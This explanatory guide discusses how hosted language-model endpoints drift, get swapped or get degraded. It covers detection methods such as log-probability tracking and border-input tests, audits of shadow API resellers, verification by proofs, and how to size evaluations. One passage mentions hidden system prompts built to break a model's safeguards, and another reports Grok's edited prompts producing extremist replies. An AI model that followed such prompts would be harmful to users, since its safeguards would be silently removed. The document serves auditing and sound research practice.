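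A dated snapshot would not have protected either of them, because a provider can keep a model's version fixed and still serve it badly. The platform also mattered, with misrouted requests on Amazon's service peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A study of Sonnet 4 from the last days of August 2025 can therefore still fairly describe what some customers received. But it is poor evidence of how Sonnet 4 performs when Anthropic serves it as intended, and the researchers can't fix this by deleting the affected replies because they can't identify them.

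People can also change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X:

- In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.
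- In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the prompt and began to publish Grok's system prompts.
- In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. This time the change was xAI's own. The company said that an update had been live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users of X, and had nothing to do with the underlying language model.

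A researcher who used xAI's API with her own system prompt on those days might have seen none of this. One who collected Grok's public replies would have recorded it accurately, and her record is still good evidence of what xAI's product did. It isn't evidence of how Grok behaves today, or of how the same weights behave under other instructions. Outsiders can use the published prompts to help date a change, but they can't confirm that the published text is the one in use.

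### Evidence of stability

Endpoints can also be steady. In the same late summer as Anthropic's bugs, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues had teams of AI agents search simulated particle-collision data for signs of a new particle (*Agents of Discovery*, 2026). They repeated one version of the task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend, and found that average results stayed relatively stable. The service answered faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it.

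This result is mildly reassuring. Diefenbacher and colleagues submitted 16 runs for each comparison, of which five failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. They treat these failures as normal fluctuation but describe no statistical test. GPT-4.1's results on this task were also very scattered, with a few runs far above the rest, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Five days is too short a period to support the researchers' view that the outcome is promising for long-term stability.

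The mental-health study covers a longer period. GPT-4o, one of the original judges for MentalBench, was still available. When Sprigler and colleagues used it again on the same models, its scores were nearly identical to the published ones. Most of the average scores on CounselBench were also within 0.05 of the originals, even though the team had to replace several models. An old result from a live endpoint may still hold, but a reader can't know that without a new test or some other sign that the endpoint hasn't changed.

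### What survives a change

Suppose a team reports that an endpoint gave unsafe answers to 27 of the team's 300 questions about children's medicines between 3 and 7 March 2026. If the count was right, the statement stays true after the provider updates or retires the model. Readers can check it if the team has archived the questions, the complete replies and the scoring rules. A doctor who disagrees with the definition of "unsafe" can rescore the replies and get a different count.

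"This model gives unsafe advice about children's medicines" is a claim about the present. If the evidence for it is a test run in March, the claim depends on the endpoint still behaving as it did then. Once there is reason to think the endpoint has changed, someone has to test it again before repeating the claim. If the new test finds only safe answers, that doesn't make the March finding wrong, because the provider may have fixed the problem, possibly in response to that finding.

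If a team found in March that one model was safer than another and only one of them has changed since, it is better to retest both in the same week with the same harness. Retesting only the changed model would mean comparing scores from different dates and possibly from different judges. If either model has been withdrawn, the original comparison applies only to the models as they were in March.

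An archive can also include only what the researchers are allowed to publish. Bae and colleagues released their outputs, but for copyright reasons they removed the human translations and masked long stretches of source text in 189 records where a model had copied the original. Other people can still check whether each model got the names right, but for those 189 records they can't recompute the score that measures how closely a translation matches the human one. No archive contains answers to questions the team didn't ask while the endpoint was available.

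## Can an outsider tell whether the model behind an endpoint has been changed or swapped?

A team that wants to repeat its March finding about children's medicines could first check whether the endpoint still produces the same kind of text as it did in March, which is cheaper than sending all 300 questions again. Several research groups have built tests for silent changes, which are changes in an endpoint's behaviour that the provider has not announced. The cheapest of these tests costs cents a year to run.

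The same model can answer the same question in different ways, so the tests compare distributions of answers rather than one old answer with one new one. For any prompt, a model gives each possible answer some probability. Together these probabilities form a distribution, called P for a reference and Q for the endpoint under test. The tester can't see P or Q but can sample from both by sending the same prompts many times. A two-sample test then estimates how likely it is that samples this different would arise if P and Q were the same. The test's false-alarm rate, usually set at 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The test's power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and it depends on how large that difference is.

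The choice of reference determines what a test can show. To find out whether an endpoint has changed since March, a tester can compare its current answers with those she collected in March, without knowing which model wrote them. This comparison won't reveal whether the endpoint has served the wrong model since its first day. To check whether it serves the model its provider advertises, she needs a reference she trusts. For an open-weight model, she can run the published weights herself. For a closed model, the best available reference is the developer's own endpoint, so she can check a reseller against the developer but has nothing to check the developer against.

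### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the problem in this form and tested several ways of measuring the distance between P and Q. An obvious method is to count how often the two sides give exactly the same answer. It works badly for long answers, because even two answers from the same model rarely match word for word. Their preferred method lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If $k(y, y')$ is that count, the distance is

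$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(p, p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q, q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p, q)]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are two answers from the reference, $q$ and $q'$ are two from the endpoint, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also agree at 12, and a reference answer agrees with an endpoint answer at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If P and Q were the same, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero, apart from chance.

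The tester can use a permutation test to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce. For each prompt, she pools all the answers and splits them at random into two new groups. She then recomputes the distance, and repeats the process hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, she concludes that P and Q differ.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and collected 10 answers of up to 50 tokens for each passage. With this much data, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It usually detected when they had replaced a model with a different one, but it missed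 swaps between Llama models of different sizes or generations about a quarter of the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven endpoints did not match the weights that Meta, the developer, had released. If all 31 had matched, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two, so chance can't explain the result. Some of the eleven were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

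### Reading the probabilities of one token

A tester who sees only a model's text has to ask the same question dozens of times and count the answers to learn that the model gives some word a probability of 30%. Some services return the log probability (the logarithm of the probability) of each of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures to test an endpoint with the single letter "x" as the prompt and a one-token answer.

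The figures vary slightly from one request to the next, for the reasons that make answers vary at temperature zero, so the tester can't simply check whether they have stayed the same. She sends the prompt several times in each period and averages the log probability of each token. The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

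Here $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the first and second periods. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.58 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, then $S$ is (0.08 + 0.10)/2, or 0.09. A permutation test again shows whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Such a small sample can work because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and therefore the probabilities of the first token it produces after almost any prompt. To check this, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They gave some versions a little extra training, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the weights of the rest. They compared their method with the test of Gao and colleagues and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.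 The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Whole answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

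The costs assume hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The intervals for the first two tests overlap, so it is uncertain whether the method is more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it costs far less. It also detected much smaller changes. It was still reliable when the researchers had deleted about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions became reliable only when one in 16 was deleted, and the whole-answer test only when half were.

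The main drawback is that most services don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a request through the reseller OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold them, because researchers have used them to work out details of a closed model's design. Access can also disappear. On 24 September 2025, within an hour, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

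### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, gets close to this sensitivity from text alone. Its method searches for "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same score.

The method depends on temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by $d$. The softmax formula gives the first token a probability of

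$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

If the scores are tied, $p$ is 50% at every temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, a difference that would take many thousands of answers to detect. At 0.1 it rises to 52.5%, at 0.01 to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. At that lowest temperature, an endpoint that used to alternate between two words now almost always gives the same one, and a tester could notice that within a few requests.

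Lowering the temperature helps only near a tie. Detection gets easier as the probability moves further for a given change, and harder as random variation in the answers grows. For two tokens, the paper's formula for the balance between the two becomes

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{T^2}\,p(1-p)$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and $\delta$ measures how strongly the change affects the gap between the scores. At a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, $\text{SNR}^2$ rises from $0.25\,\delta^2$ to $25\,\delta^2$. If the scores start one point apart, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and over the same range $\text{SNR}^2$ falls from about $0.2\,\delta^2$ to $0.005\,\delta^2$. The model gives the same word every time, and a small change to it leaves that word in place.

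Rounding produces many exact ties, though in theory they should almost never happen. Small variations in a hosted model's scores then keep changing which option it chooses. To find border inputs, the tester sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She then samples the chosen prompts 50 times as a reference and sends each one three times at every later check. On altered versions of nine open models, five such prompts gave an accuracy of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The whole-answer test, which works better at temperature zero than at its original setting, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

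Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. Using up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised the share to 76%, and letting some models write out reasoning first raised it to 78%. These figures are the share of endpoints where the method can be used, not the share that changed.

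The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier, smaller list, once a day for 23 days, and found lasting changes on eight. One has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026 the host Together AI announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. This confirms that the method can detect a real replacement. The changes on the other seven have no confirmed cause, although two may be connected to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

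The method fails when the tester can't see the first token. Two Amazon endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which is where the first token appears. The tester must also be able to set the temperature, which some services, such as Moonshot AI's in thinking mode, don't allow.

### Allowing for hosts that alter outputs honestly

To check whether a host serves the open model it advertises, a tester can run a trusted copy on her own machine as often as she likes and send only a few queries to the endpoint. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. The tester scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local model, then ranks the endpoint's answer to each prompt among the local ones. If the models are the same, the endpoint's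 answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over the 100 prompts. If they bunch up, the models differ. The prompts look like normal traffic, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognise.

The test detected hidden system prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and it caught many cases of 4-bit quantisation. It almost never detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. It was less affected than the whole-answer test by one trivial difference. On a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the whole-answer test reported a difference every time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted the text by one character. When they restored the space, the rate of reported differences fell to 21%.

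A missing space is one of many ways in which a host can alter a model's output without replacing the model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, argue that these alterations should change what an audit tests. Hosts choose their own default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. No single reference set-up can represent all these variations, so a test that relies on one may accuse an honest host. But if the test tolerates every honest variation, it may miss the dishonesty that concerns them, in which a host answers only some requests, perhaps one in ten, with a cheaper model.

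The method distinguishes a host's settings, which shift all the answers in a batch, from a substitute model, which produces a few answers that look odd among the rest. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each answer is under that model, compared with what would be expected of the model's own text. She then adjusts the temperature in that calculation until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. To set the limit for that count, she generates answers from the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 plausible settings and takes the most permissive result.

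Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. They had classed all 26 as honest, and the method flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

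The method's results depend heavily on what the tester counts as honest. When the permitted settings excluded repetition penalties, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits, because the developer applies such a penalty. Another host openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nobody had shown that it served the wrong model. With long answers, the method almost never detected substitution by the previous Qwen release, as served on the developer's own platform, even when one request in four was substituted.

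The false-alarm figures also need some caution, because Mei and colleagues had no independent proof of which weights the endpoints ran. They classed endpoints as honest based on documentation, metadata and a 20-prompt check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was serving a substitute model, the method's failure to flag it would have been counted as a success.

### How often monitored endpoints changed

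The log-probability test is cheap enough to run continuously. In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues ran it every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers and collected more than 1.7 million responses. Some endpoints were in the study longer than others, and their monitoring times add up to 42.8 endpoint-years.

With an ordinary 5% threshold, a test that runs every hour would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, too many to be useful. The researchers instead compared each 24 hours of data with the previous 24 hours, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule filters out most noise, but it also hides small changes and very gradual ones.

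They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. The counts by provider suggest that two of the other three were on Microsoft's Azure and one was at xAI. One of those Azure endpoints served OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a partner's service isn't necessarily as stable as the developer's own.

The figure of 34 partly reflects monitoring time. Companies that mainly host open models accounted for about three quarters of it, so they would have had most of the changes even at the same rate as the others. But their rate was also higher, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year against 0.3 for OpenAI, Azure and xAI together. A host can change how it serves a model even when the model's weights are published.

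Across all the endpoints, there were 37 changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. If changes arrive at random at a steady rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. This is $e^{-0.86 \times 30/365}$, or 93%, for 30 days and $e^{-0.86}$, or 42%, for a year. On these figures, an endpoint would probably not change detectably during a study that finishes within a month, but it is more likely than not to change within a year of publication.

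The pooled rate can be badly wrong for any one provider, as the same calculation shows for some of them.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes | Chance of none in 30 days | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 83% | 11% |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 86% | 15% |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 93% | 43% |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 97% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |
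| All ten | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 93% | 42% |

At the pooled rate, OpenAI's endpoints should have had about six changes in total, and the chance of seeing none would have been well under 1%, so the providers clearly differ. But OpenAI's true rate could still be above zero. If changes were independent, a rate of 0.4 per endpoint per year would produce no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years about 6% of the time.

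The suspected changes probably aren't independent, since one software update can affect many of a provider's endpoints on the same day. Two of the 37 appeared on a free endpoint and also on its paid version. The rates are therefore based on fewer separate events than the number of suspected changes, and xAI's rate is based on a single event.

The sample also includes only services that return log probabilities. None of its endpoints are run by Anthropic or Google, so the study can't give a rate for Claude or Gemini. Its pooled rate may not apply to the hosts in the border-input study either. That study found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the pooled rate, but the border-input study covered different hosts and counted changes by a different rule.

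### Shadow APIs

Some researchers use resellers instead of a provider's official service, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in every country and their prices are high for a student. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers they call shadow APIs. These sell access to well-known models with their own credentials, get around regional restrictions, and don't publish where they send requests. OpenRouter and Azure don't count as shadow APIs because they document their sources.

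Zhang and colleagues searched the code that accompanies published papers and found 17 such services in use across 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services have since closed.

The team examined three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. It used the developers' official endpoints as the reference. To identify the model behind each endpoint, the team used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match among known models. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

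The team tested the program on six of its own endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The program wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues' whole-answer test missed a substitute 19% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce about one mismatch, so eleven mismatches are strong evidence that something was wrong with many of the endpoints tested.

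The evidence about which model was answering is weaker. On two of the services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet these endpoints' accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5, far better than such a small model should manage. A fingerprinting program can only match an endpoint to models in its reference set, so GLM-4-9B may have been the nearest match to a model outside that set. Some mismatches also pointed to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5.

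All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, while Google's own endpoint scored 83.82%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, though they couldn't confirm it. A medical study that used one of these services could have named the right model and still reported less than half the accuracy it achieves on Google's endpoint.

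The audit shows that a reader of one of the 187 papers can't assume that the named model produced the results. It doesn't show that the papers are wrong, because the team tested three of the 17 services, during one period, and didn't rerun any paper's experiments. The price of an endpoint did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

### Interpreting an alarm or a pass

An alarm means that the outputs differ, not necessarily that the model is worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, on an endpoint hosted by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues think the host probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer. A safety fix would also set off an alarm, and so would a move to better hardware if it altered the rounding enough. The team has to ask the medical questions again to find out whether the answers have become more dangerous.

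The sensitivity that makes these tests useful also means that a positive result may not show what kind of change occurred. When Gao and colleagues gave a small Llama model a little extra training on computer code, their test detected the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. A tester who saw only that result would know that something had changed but could not guess that the change involved code.

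The cause usually stays unknown too. New weights, a new system prompt, quantisation and an engine update can all change the same probabilities, and the log-probability method does not distinguish between them. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

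A pass is harder to interpret than an alarm. It means the test found no difference of the kind it can detect in the answers it collected. The one-token tests ignore everything after the first token, so they would miss a host that shortened its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early. They are also poorly suited to detecting changes in safeguards, because the letter "x" would not trigger a medical or cybersecurity filter even if the provider made that filter much stricter. A team that studies refusals would need test prompts close to the filter's threshold.

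A fault that affects only some requests can also go undetected. When Anthropic's routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days if requests were misrouted at random. With sticky routing, the monitor could have encountered it far more often or not at all.

The team with the March finding would probably benefit most from starting a cheap test before the study begins and keeping it running afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues propose their method as a first alert that leads to a fuller investigation. If the test raised an alarm during data collection, the team would know to analyse the answers from before and after that date separately. After an alarm in June, it would know to retest the March result. The team can't add the test later, because it needs reference samples from the time of the study.

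### Proof from the provider

The methods described so far rely on inference from outputs. To settle the matter, a provider could supply evidence about the computation itself, using cryptography or special hardware.

With the cryptographic method, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that it can calculate only from one exact set of weights. With each answer it then supplies a mathematical proof that it computed the answer from those weights. If this is a zero-knowledge proof, the user can check it without learning anything about the weights, so the method could work for closed models. But producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system of this kind from 2024, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The proof is only about 200 kilobytes. A service that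 has to answer in seconds can't prove every answer this way, though it might manage proofs for a few chosen at random.

A system called TOPLOC needs less computation but provides less of that secrecy. The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers the model produced while answering, and a checker with the same weights recomputes those numbers and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. This suits open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust the checker with its weights.

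The hardware method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When software and weights load into it, the chip computes a code from them and signs the code with a key the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature and compares the code with the one she expects, which she can calculate from the published files if the model is open. For a closed model, she can confirm only that the code is the same as last month's, or that it matches one the developer has published. The method avoids the minutes of extra computing for each answer, but the provider has to run the model on suitable chips and the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Zhang and colleagues recommend open models served this way to researchers who don't need the most capable closed ones.

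Either kind of proof could settle whether a host had swapped or quantised a model, but it would cover only the parts of the system that the provider included. If the filters and system prompt ran outside the protected area, the provider could change them, and a parent's question about paracetamol could get a different answer next month even though the weights were proved identical. Both methods also depend on the provider's cooperation, and the more a provider has to hide, the less reason it has to cooperate. Returning log probabilities would be a much smaller step for the provider. It would not prove which weights ran, but it would let outsiders monitor an endpoint for 14 cents a year.

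## How many prompts, repeats and days does a claim need?

An endpoint that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would probably not score exactly 83% on another 100 questions of the same kind, so testers report a confidence interval to show how far off the score might be. ISED uses this example and gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

The simplest way to calculate an interval starts with the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score from the true value. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent answers, it is

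$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 3.8 percentage points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 76% to 90%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples and for percentages near 0 or 100, gives ISED's figures.

If many teams each drew 100 random questions from the same large pool and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the endpoint's score on the whole pool. ISED describes the interval more loosely, as the range of scores to expect from a new set of similar questions. That range is wider than the interval, because chance affects the new score too. About one new score in six would fall outside an interval calculated from the first set.

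The interval accounts only for what varied during the test: the choice of questions and the randomness in each answer. If the tester sent all 100 questions on one Tuesday, through one host and at one effort setting, the interval does not account for differences between days, hosts or settings. The team that found 27 unsafe answers to 300 questions about children's medicines can calculate an interval of 6% to 13%, but it applies only to similar questions sent to the same endpoint during the same five days in March.

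### Prompts, days and repeats

Suppose a tester sends each of $P$ prompts $R$ times a day for $D$ days and averages all the scores. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{PDR}$$

The prompt variance, $\sigma_P^2$, measures how much the success rate differs between prompts. The day variance, $\sigma_D^2$, measures how much the overall rate changes from day to day. The residual variance, $\sigma_R^2$, measures how much results vary when the tester repeats one prompt on one day. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula without the day term. Engineers who test military equipment already account for variation between days in a similar way, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*.

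The formula shows why the number of responses alone is a poor guide to precision. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each on one day, and 50% of the 1,000 responses succeed. If every prompt either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the standard error is 5 points, the same as for 100 independent responses. If every prompt succeeds half the time, all 1,000 responses count as independent and the standard error is 1.6 points. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the residual variance is 1/6, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points, the same as for 250 independent responses.

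With that even spread, Miller calculates that asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it usually gave to a true-or-false question, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. In his example, this triples the prompt variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce prompt variance.

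Suppose the true rate also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the day variance is 0.0009. The table uses these illustrative values to compare four ways of allocating 3,000 responses to estimate the average rate over a longer period, such as a month.

| Prompts | Days | Repeats per prompt per day | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
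| 300 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 |

Even a million prompts on one day can't bring the standard error for the month below 3 points. The tester also can't detect the problem from her own data, because one day gives no information about how much results vary from day to day. With 3,000 prompts on one day, she would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points and report her result as accurate to within 1.8 points, when as an estimate for the month it is accurate only to within about 6 points.

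If she doesn't need to follow individual prompts over time, she can send 300 new prompts on each of the ten days. This gives her 3,000 different prompts and lowers the standard error to 1.3 points, less than in any row of the table.

The real variances are unknown at the start. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that a small pilot run can be used to estimate them and to find which change to the design would improve precision most. A week-long pilot gives only a rough estimate of the day variance, because it covers only seven days. The formula also assumes that good and bad days come at random. If the provider replaces the model on day 12, an average over the month describes neither version, which is one reason to run a test for silent changes alongside the study.

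### How much hosted models vary from day to day

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same multiple-choice physics question to a dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.632. The average did not drift over that period, but they found daily and weekly cycles, which they say account for about 20% of the variation in the three-hourly averages and can move the score by 14% of the scale from peak to trough. They suggest that providers may serve models more cheaply at busy times, though they didn't test this.

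The study's published figures suggest that the real swings are smaller. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have one of about 0.082 even if the endpoint never changed. The reported results imply that the averages' actual standard deviation was about 0.083. After allowing for chance, the endpoint's true variation could have a standard deviation of anywhere from zero to about 3 points. The analysis also checked about 87 possible frequencies, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, so it would be expected to find about four significant ones by chance, and it found six. The study is therefore weak evidence of regular cycles, and it covers only one question on one model. Its advice to spread data collection evenly over one or more whole weeks takes little extra effort and is still worth following.

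Model rankings on daily leaderboards can also change within days. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) run about 100 short everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, on many hosted models every day and on the most expensive ones less often. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 but lost to it on the 23rd and 26th. They conclude that performance varies meaningfully from day to day.

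However, each model attempts each task only once per run, so the day variance and the residual variance can't be separated. The two models averaged 73% and 72% over the period. With 100 tasks and a residual variance of 1/6, the difference between their scores in a single run would have a standard error of almost 6 points from chance alone. Even if the models' answers were much more consistent than that, their ranking would often change between runs. Repeating each task a few times each day would show whether the days really differ.

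### The questions in a test and the questions they stand for

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report separates two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all possible questions similar to them.

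A claim about a fixed set of questions and a claim about the wider topic can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. If the medical team wants to know how often the endpoint gives unsafe answers to just its 300 questions, prompt variance doesn't matter, and the team can make the interval very narrow by repeating each question. If it wants the rate for questions about children's medicines in general, it must include prompt variance, and after a few repeats only more questions will narrow the interval much.

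Keller and colleagues tested 22 hosted models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, treating the questions as a random sample from a wider set. According to NIST's *New Report*, the mixed models gave about the same accuracies as simple averages, but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its model beat a rival's on GPQA Diamond without having shown that it is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

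The mixed models also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to give a mix of right and wrong answers to the same argument question.

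These gains depend on the extra assumptions in a mixed model, some of which the analyst can check against the data. It's harder to check what the wider set is. If the medical team drew its 300 questions at random from a log of real parents' questions, the wider set is that log. If three clinicians wrote the questions, the wider set is everything those clinicians might have written, which may be quite different from what parents type.

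Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same applies to paraphrases and translations of a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of a question together.

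### Repeated runs as a measure of reliability

Repeats can also measure how consistent an agent is. If two AI agents each complete 80% of their tasks, one might always fail the same fifth of the tasks while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task. If each attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and the second on about 33%. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

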